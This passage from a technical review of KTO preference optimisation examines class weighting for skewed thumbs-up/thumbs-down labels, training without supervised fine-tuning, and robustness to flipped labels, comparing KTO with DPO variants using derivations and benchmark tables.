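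In experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, an effective good-to-bad ratio of 4:3 worked best on skewed samples of the mixture of SHP, Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant, whichever label was rarer, while 1:1 worked best on UltraFeedback. A 4:3 ratio gives good examples slightly more weight than bad ones, whereas Kahneman and Tversky found that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_U$, the weight on bad examples, for tasks in which avoiding bad outputs is especially important.

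The weights also set the share of good labels above which KTO makes a response more likely. To derive this threshold, suppose a share $q$ of a response's labels are good, and let $u$ be β times its distance from the reference point. Its expected loss is

$$q\lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) + (1-q)\lambda_U\,\sigma(u) = q\lambda_D + \big[(1-q)\lambda_U - q\lambda_D\big]\sigma(u).$$

Raising the response's probability raises $\sigma(u)$, which lowers the loss only if the bracket is negative. KTO therefore pushes the response up when

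$$q > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U}.$$

With weights of 13.33 and 1, the threshold falls from the default 50% to 1/14.33, or about 7%.

Most datasets have one label per response, so $q$ is either 0 or 1. The threshold still matters because training on one response also changes the probability of similar ones. If many answers open with an apology, for example, the labels on all of them determine whether the model apologises more or less. It is therefore more useful to think of $q$ as the share of good labels on a type of answer.

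A threshold of 7% is right for the 90% test. Discarding good labels at random lowers their share in every type of answer, and the weight compensates for this. The table shows three types of answer, each with 1,000 labels before the removal.

| Original labels, good and bad | After discarding 90% of the good ones | Share good | Good labels times 13.33 | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 60 and 400 | 13.0% | 800 | Up |
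| 450 and 550 | 45 and 550 | 7.6% | 600 | Up |
| 300 and 700 | 30 and 700 | 4.1% | 400 | Down |

Without the weight, KTO would push all three types down, including the one that most raters liked. With a weight of 10, the threshold is 50% approval in the original data. Raising the weight by a third, to 13.33, lowers the threshold to 43%, so the second type also goes up. In both cases the average push is in the same direction as with all the data, but it is noisier because it uses only a tenth of the good labels.

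### When the skew is real

The same weights can do harm when good labels are rare because most of the answers are bad. Suppose a weak model gets one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, and raters marked everything it wrote. A type of answer with 80 good labels and 920 bad ones has an approval rate of 8%, just above the threshold. After weighting, the good labels count as 1,067 against 920, so KTO makes the model more likely to give a type of answer that raters disliked 92% of the time.

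At an effective ratio of 1, the threshold equals the overall share of good labels in the data. KTO then raises the probability of any answer with a higher share of good labels than this average, even if the average is very low. This may be acceptable for a developer who only wants to improve on the current model, since an answer that 20% of raters like is better than one that 5% like. But raising the probability of a mediocre answer can also lower the probability of answers that nobody has rated, some of which may be much better.

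The problem also occurs when good labels outnumber bad ones. At ten to one, an effective ratio of 4/3 requires $\lambda_D = 1$ and $\lambda_U = 7.5$, which puts the threshold at 88%. KTO would then make an answer less likely even if 85% of raters approved of it.

The right weight depends on why one label is scarce. If satisfied users are a tenth as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, whatever the answer, the missing clicks have the same effect as removing good labels at random, and giving good labels a weight of 10 corrects for it. If everyone clicks and most answers are poor, equal weights give the right threshold. Both situations can produce the same counts of good and bad labels, so the rule can't distinguish them. A developer could tell which one applies by paying raters to mark a random sample of responses and comparing their approval rate with the rate from clicks.

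On balanced data, doubling $\lambda_D$ lowered Zephyr's GSM8K score by more than 10 points, and halving it lowered the BBH score by more than 20. A developer who mistakes widespread dislike for selective clicking could choose weights that are off by a factor of ten. Users may also click selectively in different ways for different kinds of answers or prompts, in which case no single pair of weights can correct the skew.

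### Alternatives to changing the weights

Instead of changing the class weights, a developer with 1,000 good examples and 10,000 bad ones could balance the data by undersampling, or randomly discarding 9,000 of the bad examples. Training becomes faster and every batch has a reasonable mix of labels, but the discarded examples may have contained mistakes that appear nowhere else in the data.

Oversampling keeps every example and repeats each good one ten times. For a given state of the model, the average gradient then points in the same direction as with $\lambda_D = 10$, so oversampling restores the 50% threshold on the original labels, as reweighting does. If the skew is real, both oversampling and undersampling have the same fault as reweighting.

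Reweighting makes updates less even than oversampling does. At a 1:10 ratio of good to bad examples, a batch of 32 contains about three good examples on average, and one batch in 20 contains none. In a batch of eight, the chance of having none is 47%. Reweighting makes good examples count for more only in the batches that contain them, while oversampling spreads them across more batches. With oversampling, KTO's update for an example can also shrink between repeats as the example becomes more likely, whereas reweighting applies the full weight of 10 at once. However, oversampling makes the run longer (20,000 examples instead of 11,000) and increases the risk that the model memorises the repeated responses.

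The ratio of good to bad examples can also affect KTO's reference point. If ten elevenths of a batch are bad, and the model has learned to avoid bad responses whatever the prompt, KTO's estimate of the reference point will tend to fall to its floor of zero. Fixing the estimate at zero lowered Zephyr's GSM8K score by four points even with balanced data. Oversampling the good examples would avoid some of this effect, but reweighting would not, because it doesn't change the mix of examples in the batch.

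A developer may also be able to build pairs from the remaining data and use DPO. This would have been easy in the 90% test, where a tenth of the pairs survived. But data from thumbs-up buttons may contain no prompt with both a good and a bad response. Matching a good response to one prompt with a bad response to another doesn't work, because the two prompts have different normalising sums $Z(x)$, which no longer cancel. The developer would have to generate second responses and pay someone to compare them, an expense that single labels were meant to avoid.

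No published experiment seems to have compared all four approaches on the same skewed data. Oversampling looks like a reasonable first choice for moderate skew if the extra computation is acceptable, but that suggestion is based on how the loss works, and nobody has tested it in this setting.

### Independent tests with skewed labels

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) reports the closest independent test, which is harsher than the original. It split the pairs in Anthropic-HH and discarded 99% of either the good or the bad responses. It then trained Pythia-6.9B on the rest, either about 1,700 good responses and 170,000 bad ones or the reverse. DeepSeek-V3 compared each model's answers with the responses that the human raters had preferred.

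With 1% of the bad responses, KTO won 48.3% of comparisons. With 1% of the good ones, it won only 22.6%, and the model often produced repeated or meaningless tokens. Raising β tenfold and then a hundredfold did not fix this.

The class weights could explain part of the failure. At a ratio of 1:100, $\lambda_D$ should be at least 100 under the rule. If both weights were 1, almost every type of answer would have been far below the 50% threshold, and KTO would have lowered the probability of nearly every response in the data. Many "bad" responses in Anthropic-HH are fluent and reasonable, so a model that learns to avoid them all could easily end up producing gibberish. Guo and colleagues discuss β, but not the class weights, as a remedy for KTO, so the result is weak evidence about KTO with the recommended settings.

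Results for PRO, the paper's method, suggest that correct weights might not have been enough. For binary labels, PRO subtracts the average label from each one. With one good response for every 100 bad ones, a good response scores about +0.99 and a bad one about −0.01, so the two classes have equal total influence, as they do in KTO at an effective ratio of 1. Yet PRO at first did even worse than KTO, with a win rate of 5.6%.

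The win rate recovered when Guo and colleagues strengthened the term that keeps the model close to the reference model. In PRO, this term also covers responses outside the data, treating them all as a single response. It limits how far their total probability can move, so training can't shift all the probability it takes from bad examples to these responses. Raising the term's coefficient, α, from 2.5 to 10 brought the win rate to 35.2%. The win rate reached 57.2% at 17.5 and fell to 52.0% at 25. KTO's β does not have the same effect, because it changes how quickly the push on each response in the data fades and does not act on responses outside the data.

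The best of these results is higher than the 53.4% that PRO reached with all the good examples. Removing 99% of them is unlikely to have made the data more informative. More likely, α had also been too low for the full dataset, or choosing the best of four values inflated the result. In either case, the number of good labels evidently didn't limit performance on Anthropic-HH. This strengthens the suspicion about the 90% test, whose training mixture included the same dataset.

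Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, varied the ratio more gradually. Their model was LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability of an answer requires too much computation in such a model, so they used an estimate of a lower bound on it in the KTO loss. They trained on about 13,500 labelled examples and weighted the classes to keep the effective ratio at 1.

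The model trained on all the data won 65.9% of comparisons with the original model, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Removing either good or bad examples lowered the win rate, but removing good ones lowered it much more. Shorter training cannot explain the difference, since removing bad examples shortens a run just as much. Jindal and colleagues link the difference to the KTO designers' finding that weighting good examples slightly more heavily works best.

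The result is harder to apply to standard KTO because the reference point here is the average implicit reward of the batch. Standard KTO instead estimates it from responses matched to the wrong prompts. When most responses in a batch are bad, the average falls as their rewards fall. The bad responses therefore stay near the reference point, where KTO's updates are strongest, while the few good ones soon rise far above it and get weaker updates. This could make a shortage of good examples more harmful than under standard KTO.

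Still, both independent groups, working with very different kinds of model, found that a shortage of good examples does more damage than a shortage of bad ones. Good examples are probably harder to replace because they show the model what to write, while bad ones only rule things out. This is discouraging for a product that collects mostly complaints. A product with mostly approving users is in a better position, although the high threshold for mostly positive data may then work against answers that are merely good.

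Neither group ran DPO on the reduced data, so their results show how unpaired methods respond to skew, but not whether KTO handles it better than DPO would with the remaining pairs.

### A few pairs and a lot of unlabelled text

Scarcity can also mean having few labels of either kind. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) cite a cost of up to $10–30 for each expert comparison. At that price, the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback would cost between $600,000 and $1.8 million. Their experiments used 1% or 10% of the pairs in three datasets, and their baselines included DPO and KTO. KTO used split pairs, so it had equal numbers of good and bad examples. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

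| Preference data | Model | DPO, 1% | KTO, 1% | DPO, 10% | KTO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 18.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | 12.1 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Medical | Mistral-7B | 8.7 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Medical | Llama 3 8B | 2.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 14.2 |
| Business | Mistral-7B | 15.0 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| Business | Llama 3 8B | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

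KTO did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, though usually by about a point or less. Unlike the earlier benchmark studies, this one tried a very wide range of learning rates. On UltraFeedback, the learning rate chosen for KTO was ten times DPO's with Mistral and five times DPO's with Llama 3, as KTO's designers recommend. The Llama 3 results on UltraFeedback are modest evidence that KTO does better against DPO when its learning rate is high enough.

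But the training may have changed some of these models very little. The 611 pairs that make up 1% of UltraFeedback allow only about ten updates in batches of 64. Mistral's scores of 17.0% and 16.4% are close to the 17.1% that Meng and colleagues measured for its instruction-tuned version before preference training. All the Llama 3 scores are well below the 26.0% they measured for that model, so either the training made the model worse or the two groups tested the models differently.

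Lee and colleagues' own method, SSPO, adds single responses that have no labels. It trains on the pairs with the SimPO loss and picks the threshold on the model's rewards that would misclassify the fewest winning and losing responses. It then labels each unlabelled response "good" if its reward is above the threshold and "bad" if it is below, and trains on those labels too. At first only the pairs affect training. Their weight then shrinks towards their share of the data, which is about 3% for 611 pairs and 20,786 unlabelled responses.

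The unlabelled responses came from UltraChat. With 1% of UltraFeedback, SSPO raised Mistral's length-controlled win rate to 26.7%, almost ten points above DPO and KTO. With 10%, it reached 30.0%. On Llama 3, SSPO barely beat KTO with 1% of the pairs, but with 10% it reached 20.7% and led by four points.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the invented labels. SSPO used more than 20,000 extra responses and, on Mistral, a learning rate 20 times DPO's. UltraChat's answers are long and well organised, so imitating them might have produced much of the improvement. In one example, the KTO model's answer to a question about sewing on a button was two unhelpful sentences, while the SSPO model's answer had numbered steps in the style of a similar UltraChat answer. A useful control would be SFT on the same UltraChat responses followed by DPO on the same pairs.

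The theory behind the labels also offers only a weak guarantee in practice. Lee and colleagues prove that a threshold can separate all the winning responses from all the losing ones with high probability if the two groups' rewards are far enough apart. For 611 pairs and 95% confidence, their theorem requires the average rewards to be about nine standard deviations apart, assuming the rewards follow a normal distribution. Their plots show that the two groups' rewards overlap heavily early in training, so some of the labels must be wrong.

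SSPO is fairly insensitive to its equivalent of class weights, an assumed share of good responses in the unlabelled text. Setting this share to 0.9, which gives the invented "good" labels nine times the weight of the "bad" ones, reduced Mistral's win rate from 30.0% to 25.7%, still well above every baseline. That tolerance would be useful to a developer who doesn't know the true share, though it may mean that most of the gain comes from imitation. SSPO needs some real comparisons to set its threshold, so it can't replace KTO for someone who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

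## Experiments that skip supervised fine-tuning

Most of the comparisons so far began with a model that had already been through SFT. In the original comparison of seven models, the significant gaps between KTO and DPO appeared when Ethayarajh and colleagues skipped SFT. They say that a developer with a good enough pretrained model can go straight to KTO without losing quality, while DPO always needs SFT to do its best. An independent test on Mistral-7B supports their claim about KTO, but one of the paired methods in that test could skip SFT too.

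### Why SFT normally comes first

A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both. SFT teaches it to answer, follow the markers that show whose turn it is in a chat, and produce an end token when the answer is complete. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracks how a model's expressed values change during training, describes SFT before preference training as common practice to improve stability and overall performance.

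DPO has a further reason to start from SFT. Preference datasets usually contain an SFT model's responses, so Rafailov and colleagues use that model as the reference when they have it. Otherwise, they first train a reference model to imitate the preferred responses, a kind of SFT that brings it closer to the model that generated the responses.

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained the raw Mistral-7B with DPO for one pass through UltraFeedback, without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It scored 4.76 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.64 for SFT alone and 7.00 for SFT followed by DPO. They conclude that a model without SFT cannot learn from feedback at all, but their example suggests a narrower failure. Asked a riddle about overtaking someone in a race, the DPO-only model gave the same correct answer as the model with SFT, then repeatedly printed the markers for system, user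 and assistant turns.

A base model may never have learned to stop. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes one that often gave the right answer on BBH and then continued into unrelated text, because its training had never required it to predict the end token. DPO is poorly suited to fixing this. If both responses in a pair finish with the end token, DPO raises that token's probability in one and lowers it in the other with equal strength, and the two effects largely cancel. DPO can also undo what SFT has taught. In *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue for autism therapy, the DPO model consistently gave the end token a lower probability than the SFT model did once the reference answer was complete.

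### KTO and DPO on raw Llama models

Ethayarajh and colleagues repeated their seven-model comparison without SFT. KTO alone beat DPO alone on the Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion (p < 0.01 after a correction for multiple comparisons). KTO alone also matched SFT followed by DPO on all three models. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, it was competitive with SFT followed by KTO, which was not true of any other method they tested. On the Pythia models, KTO and DPO did not differ significantly.

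Skipping SFT did less harm in this experiment than it usually would, because the SFT targets were a subset of the preferred responses. KTO alone still trained on those responses, with a different loss. When SFT uses a separate dataset, as it did for Zephyr, skipping it also means losing that data.

Without SFT, the DPO models wrote far longer responses, while KTO left the average length roughly unchanged. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the DPO models rambled and invented entire conversations. SFT evidently doesn't always prevent this, because the example they print comes from a 30-billion-parameter Llama trained with SFT before DPO. In it, the model writes both the user's and the assistant's turns in a conversation about television shows.

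Length affects the result because GPT-4 judged conciseness along with helpfulness and harmlessness. A DPO model that answered well and then kept going would have lost comparisons because of the extra text. Rejudging every response after cutting it at the first turn the model invented would show how much of KTO's lead comes from stopping in time and how much from better answers.

### Later runs on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

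A later version of the KTO paper gives recommended settings for two newer models trained on UltraFeedback, with and without SFT beforehand. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

| Model | Training | β | AlpacaEval 2 | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | SFT, then KTO | 0.05 | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | KTO | 0.10 | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | SFT, then KTO | 0.10 | 13.01 | 32.39 | 61.11 |
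| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | KTO | 0.50 | 16.63 | 20.41 | 60.35 |

On Llama 3, skipping SFT made little difference. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was well within the margin of error, and the loss on GSM8K was just over one standard error. The SFT baseline was fairly weak, though, since Meng and colleagues reached 14.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with SFT and KTO on the same base model.

Qwen gained 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, about two standard errors, and lost 12 on BBH, far too many to be chance. Its GSM8K score hardly changed, so a general loss of reasoning ability seems unlikely. BBH requires an exact match with the expected answer, so Qwen may have lost points by changing its answer format or continuing past the answer, but this is only a guess without the responses.

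β also differs between the two runs, so the whole change can't be attributed to SFT. At β = 0.5, the gradient weight KTO gives a response 10 nats from the reference point is 3% of its maximum, compared with 79% at β = 0.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values from 0.1 to 1 for smaller models that skip SFT, and from 0.01 to 0.1 for larger models that have gone through it. They also advise against fixing the reference point at zero when SFT is skipped. The table has no DPO runs, so we can't tell from it whether KTO kept its advantage on these models.

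### An independent test on Mistral-7B

Saeidi and colleagues trained the base Mistral-7B model directly on UltraFeedback with DPO, KTO, IPO and CPO. IPO and CPO are both paired methods. IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses, while CPO drops the reference model and adds an imitation term. On MT-Bench, KTO and CPO came close to the model trained with SFT on UltraChat, while DPO and IPO fell below it. The DPO result agrees with what Tunstall and colleagues found on the same model and dataset.

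The academic tests gave a very different picture.

| Training on raw Mistral-7B | MT-Bench, compared with SFT | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average of seven reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 26.8 | 60.9 | 43.7 | 66.1 |
| DPO only | Below | 36.0 | 63.1 | 51.2 | 70.6 |
| IPO only | Below | 19.9 | 62.4 | 52.3 | 70.7 |
| CPO only | Close | 34.2 | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.1 |
| KTO only | Close | 42.2 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 71.1 |

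DPO without SFT beat the SFT model by more than nine points on GSM8K and more than four on the reasoning average. Every method except IPO also scored higher on GSM8K without SFT than with it. Most of these tests are multiple choice, so the model only has to give the right option the highest probability and never has to finish a reply. GSM8K requires written solutions, but the prompt begins with five worked examples that show the format. A model can therefore do well on all of these tests and still be a bad chatbot.

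Saeidi and colleagues give no scores for Mistral-7B before any training, so their results don't show how much preference training raised scores and how much SFT lowered them. *PAFT* (2024), which studies training with SFT and DPO in parallel, includes that baseline. On Mistral-7B, DPO alone raised the average over six benchmark tasks, while SFT alone did not. At least some of DPO's lead over SFT on academic tests therefore probably comes from DPO improving the model.

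Saeidi and colleagues again used the same settings for every method, with a learning rate a tenth of what KTO's designers recommend. Their MT-Bench results without SFT appear only as a chart, but DPO's deficit here is unlikely to be due to chance, given how large it was in the Zephyr experiment.

### What KTO and CPO have in common

CPO trains on pairs, so single labels can't be the whole reason that KTO can do without SFT. Write $\rho$ for the probability of the preferred response divided by that of the other response, both under the model in training. CPO's loss then has two parts,

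$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\log\rho)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The second part is ordinary SFT on the preferred response. It pushes up that response's log-probability with a strength of 1, while the first part's strength is at most β, which was 0.1 here. As printed, the loss therefore makes imitation at least ten times as strong as preference, though software that averages the imitation term over tokens would reduce this ratio. CPO thus merges SFT with preference training rather than skipping it. ORPO is similar, since its loss also includes an SFT term. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), ORPO seemed to depend less on an SFT start than DPO, which often failed to beat a large SFT model when used alone.

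KTO has no imitation term, but it pushes on good and bad answers separately. Suppose training has made both answers to a prompt less likely, leaving the good one 10 nats below the reference point and the bad one 40 nats below. At β = 0.1, KTO pushes the good answer up with a strength of 0.020 and the bad one down with a strength of only 0.0018. Anything the two share, such as the chat format or the end token, gets a net push upwards. DPO counts this pair as correctly ranked by 30 nats and pushes the good answer up and the bad one down with the same strength, 0.0047, so the shared part gets almost no net push. DPO can therefore let both answers become less likely together, and the probability they lose can go to text outside the data, including conversations that never end.

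This explanation fits the finding that KTO keeps responses at about the same length, but it explains less well how KTO teaches a raw model to chat. At the start of training on split pairs, KTO pushes toward good answers and away from bad ones equally, so the two pushes cancel on features the answers share, as they do in DPO. KTO starts to differ from DPO only once the good and bad answers are at different distances from the reference point.

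*Better than Your Teacher* (2024) gives some support to the idea that pushing the model toward good answers matters most. On simulated household tasks, KTO with zero weight on bad examples succeeded 87.1% of the time, compared with 74.3% for DPO and 96.4% for SFT. A more direct test would add CPO's imitation term to DPO, remove it from CPO, and train both from the same raw model. If the imitation term explains the difference between the two methods, their ranking on MT-Bench should reverse.

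Response length could be a cause of DPO's low scores or just another effect of the same drift. Either way, a developer with preference data also has good answers to imitate, and can run SFT on those before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues suggest. Going straight to KTO saves a training stage but still requires good answers.

### Raw models and instruction-tuned models

"Without SFT" has two meanings in these experiments. The Llama and Mistral models above had only been pretrained, but the developer of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct had already trained it to follow instructions. The second row for Qwen therefore shows results without *further* SFT, which is a much easier condition.

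When Saeidi and colleagues started from Mistral Instruct, DPO was no longer at a disadvantage and tied with KTO on MT-Bench. Both scored slightly higher than a model given more SFT. CPO, which had done well from the raw model, came last, 0.43 points behind DPO and KTO. Its imitation term may help a model that can't yet hold a conversation but harm one that already answers better than the data it is copying.

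Whether an instruction-tuned model needs more SFT seems to depend on how new the task is. In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B Instruct learned to turn word problems into formal optimisation models. It solved 9.1% of the problems before this training, 18.9% after DPO alone, 34.1% after SFT alone, and 40.2% after SFT followed by DPO. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) reports that, on dialogues in which a model calls software tools, a DPO-style method without SFT on the task made an 8-billion-parameter model worse on every measure but one.

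By contrast, *Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025) trained an instruction-tuned model to make better use of facts it already knew. Adding SFT before or alongside DPO did not beat DPO alone. Adding SFT helped only slightly in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), which trained small models to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases. DPO alone reached 89.5% accuracy, SFT alone 89.9%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.1%. The task has only two possible answers, so learning to prefer the right one to the wrong one amounts to learning the correct label.

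The amount of SFT matters as well. Tunstall and colleagues found that after more than one pass of SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reduced the SFT learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama 3 and $10^{-6}$ for Mistral, and got better results from later preference training. Skipping SFT can therefore look better than it should if the comparison model had too much of it.

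Developers who collect thumbs-up ratings from a deployed product rarely need to skip supervised fine-tuning, because the product's model must already be able to chat before anyone can rate it. They would skip it if they used old ratings to train a new base model directly.

### Newer base models

Developers increasingly include instructions and answers in pretraining data, so a recent "raw" model may already have some ability to chat. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) ran DPO on two such models with and without SFT. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for their runs without a written reasoning step.

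| Raw model | Before training | DPO only | SFT only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7 | 2.4 | 26.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 21.7 | 28.8 | 32.5 |

DPO alone barely changed Llama's score but raised Qwen's by 17 points. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 had already received more tuning for benchmarks like these, which would make its DPO-only run closer to a run with SFT. SFT followed by DPO still scored 11 points higher than DPO alone.

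Their pairs came from the model's own responses, scored by a reward model. A raw Llama rarely writes a good answer, so the preferred response may be only the less bad of two poor ones. UltraFeedback's answers come from other models, most of which could already chat, yet DPO also failed on raw Mistral with that dataset. Better answers alone would therefore probably not have made DPO work on raw Llama. Raw Llama could still learn from a reward model without any SFT. It reached 29.8% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that keeps sampling new responses and compares each with others to the same prompt.

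Other researchers still put SFT first with newer models. *AAPA* (2025) did so with Qwen3-Base on the grounds that it lacks inherent conversational ability, and *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025) found that DPO alone did worse on reasoning problems than SFT followed by DPO in 7B and 14B models. None of these studies ran KTO from a raw model. KTO's designers appear to have done the most recent test of that kind, on Llama 3 8B, with no DPO run for comparison.

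## Experiments that corrupt the labels

KTO has a reputation for coping with bad labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, lists noisy labels among the reasons to choose it over DPO. This reputation rests mostly on the mathematics, since KTO's gradient shrinks on examples far from its reference point. Many researchers have tested DPO and its variants by deliberately corrupting labels, but few included KTO. Results from those few suggest that the shape of KTO's loss helps by a few points. They are much less informative about single labels, because the experiments used pairs.

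### What a flip does to each kind of data

In the standard design, researchers pick a share of the preference pairs at random, usually 10% to 40%, and swap their labels so that the worse answer counts as the better one. They train each method on the corrupted data and plot quality against the flip rate. The slope of the line, not its height, shows how robust a method is, because a method that is better overall can lead at every flip rate without being more robust.

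Splitting a flipped pair for KTO puts the wrong label on both answers. If 20% of the pairs are flipped, 20% of the single labels are wrong, and the errors always occur in pairs. Users who click the wrong button instead make independent errors. If 20% of clicks were wrong, the labels on a good and a bad answer would both be right 64% of the time, one would be wrong 32% of the time, and both would be wrong 4% of the time. When only one label is wrong, the two answers have the same label, so the ranking is lost but not reversed.

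At the start of training, both kinds of error weaken KTO's average push towards the better answer to 60% of its normal strength. But paired errors double the variance of the push on the gap between the answers, compared with separate errors. Separate errors can leave only one of the two labels wrong, and KTO then pushes both answers up or both down, which shifts whatever they share, such as tone or length. A flip experiment on split pairs is therefore a harsher test of ranking than separate errors at the same rate, but a poor test of damage to these shared features.

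The data also contains errors before anyone flips a label. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a usual error rate of 20% to 40% in real preference datasets. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model disagreed with 25% of the human labels in Anthropic-HH and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries. Reversing those labels increased DPO's improvement over SFT on both datasets, so more of them were probably wrong than right. If a share $n$ of the labels is already wrong and a researcher flips a share $f$ at random, the total share of wrong labels becomes $n+f-2nf$. If 25% are wrong to begin with, a "20%" experiment has 35% wrong labels and the "0%" baseline has 25%.

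### A loss like KTO's on flipped pairs

Nishimori and colleagues tested the shape of KTO's loss on pairs, without KTO's single labels or reference point. They used the loss $1-\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is β times the difference between the two implicit rewards. After SFT, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for one pass through 20,000 pairs. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. They gave Robust DPO, a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels, the true flip rate.

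| Dataset | Loss | No flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic-HH | Robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| Anthropic-HH | KTO's curve on pairs | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Robust DPO | 60.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback | KTO's curve on pairs | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

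As the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%, the lead of KTO's curve over DPO grew from 1.3 to 2.5 points on Anthropic-HH and from 3.0 to 5.2 on UltraFeedback. The theory predicts this pattern, and it appeared with pairs, so the protection doesn't depend on single labels. But more than half of each lead at 40% was there before any labels were flipped. Errors already in the data could explain that part, but so could some other advantage of the curve. The ten random seeds behind each figure varied the sampling of answers, not the training run.

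DPO was also fairly robust, losing less than five points with 40% of the labels flipped. SFT on the preferred responses may partly explain this. The damage looks larger by other measures. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how often the implicit reward ranks test pairs correctly. For DPO, this accuracy fell from 63.6% with no labels flipped to 55.2% with 40% flipped, compared with 50% for random guessing.

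A toy experiment by Nishimori and colleagues shows a much bigger benefit from KTO's curve. They trained a small network to say which of two handwritten digits is larger. With no labels flipped, the logistic loss that DPO uses reached 89.8% accuracy and KTO's curve reached 91.2%. With 30% of the labels flipped, the scores were 66.2% and 80.9%. The network saw each of its 10,000 pairs a hundred times, so it had many chances to memorise the wrong labels, while the language models saw each pair once. KTO's curve therefore probably helps more in long training runs.

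### Correcting DPO for a known flip rate

Plain DPO is a weak baseline on noisy pairs, since developers can adjust its loss for the noise. If $\ell(u)=-\log\sigma(u)$ is the DPO loss on a pair and ε is the flip rate, conservative DPO smooths the labels by training on $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-u)$. This prevents overconfidence but does not undo the flips. When one answer is clearly better and 20% of the labels are flipped, DPO's optimum gives the better answer a preference probability of 0.8 instead of 1. Conservative DPO lowers this to 0.68 because smoothing adds the same noise again.

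Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(u)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This works because averaging the robust loss over the flips gives the loss on clean labels. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the pairs contributes $\ell_{\text{robust}}(u)$ and a share $\varepsilon$ contributes $\ell_{\text{robust}}(-u)$. The terms in $\ell(-u)$ cancel, and the terms in $\ell(u)$ add up to $\ell(u)$.

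The gradient makes the mechanism plainer. Robust DPO pushes on each pair with strength

$$\beta\left[\sigma(-u)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\right],$$

which is DPO's push plus a constant. Right labels outnumber wrong ones, so the constants add up to a net push in the right direction, just large enough to replace what the flipped labels take away. The method never tries to identify the wrong labels. It even pushes harder on them than DPO does, and relies on the right ones to outweigh them.

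Wang and colleagues' unbiased DPO instead mixes the noise into the model's predicted preference before comparing it with the label, so the loss is, up to a constant, $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(u)+\varepsilon\sigma(-u)]$. Its gradient shrinks on badly misranked pairs, much as KTO's does. The table shows the size of each loss's gradient in multiples of β, with ε at 0.2. For KTO, $u$ is β times the distance from the reference point.

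| Loss | Badly wrong ($u=-4$) | Undecided ($u=0$) | Clearly right ($u=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Robust DPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased DPO | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| KTO | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A developer with pairs can therefore get KTO's main protection against noise without splitting them. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) derives the same weighting as unbiased DPO but gives each pair its own flip probability. This suits real errors better, since raters are more likely to confuse two similar answers than two very different ones.

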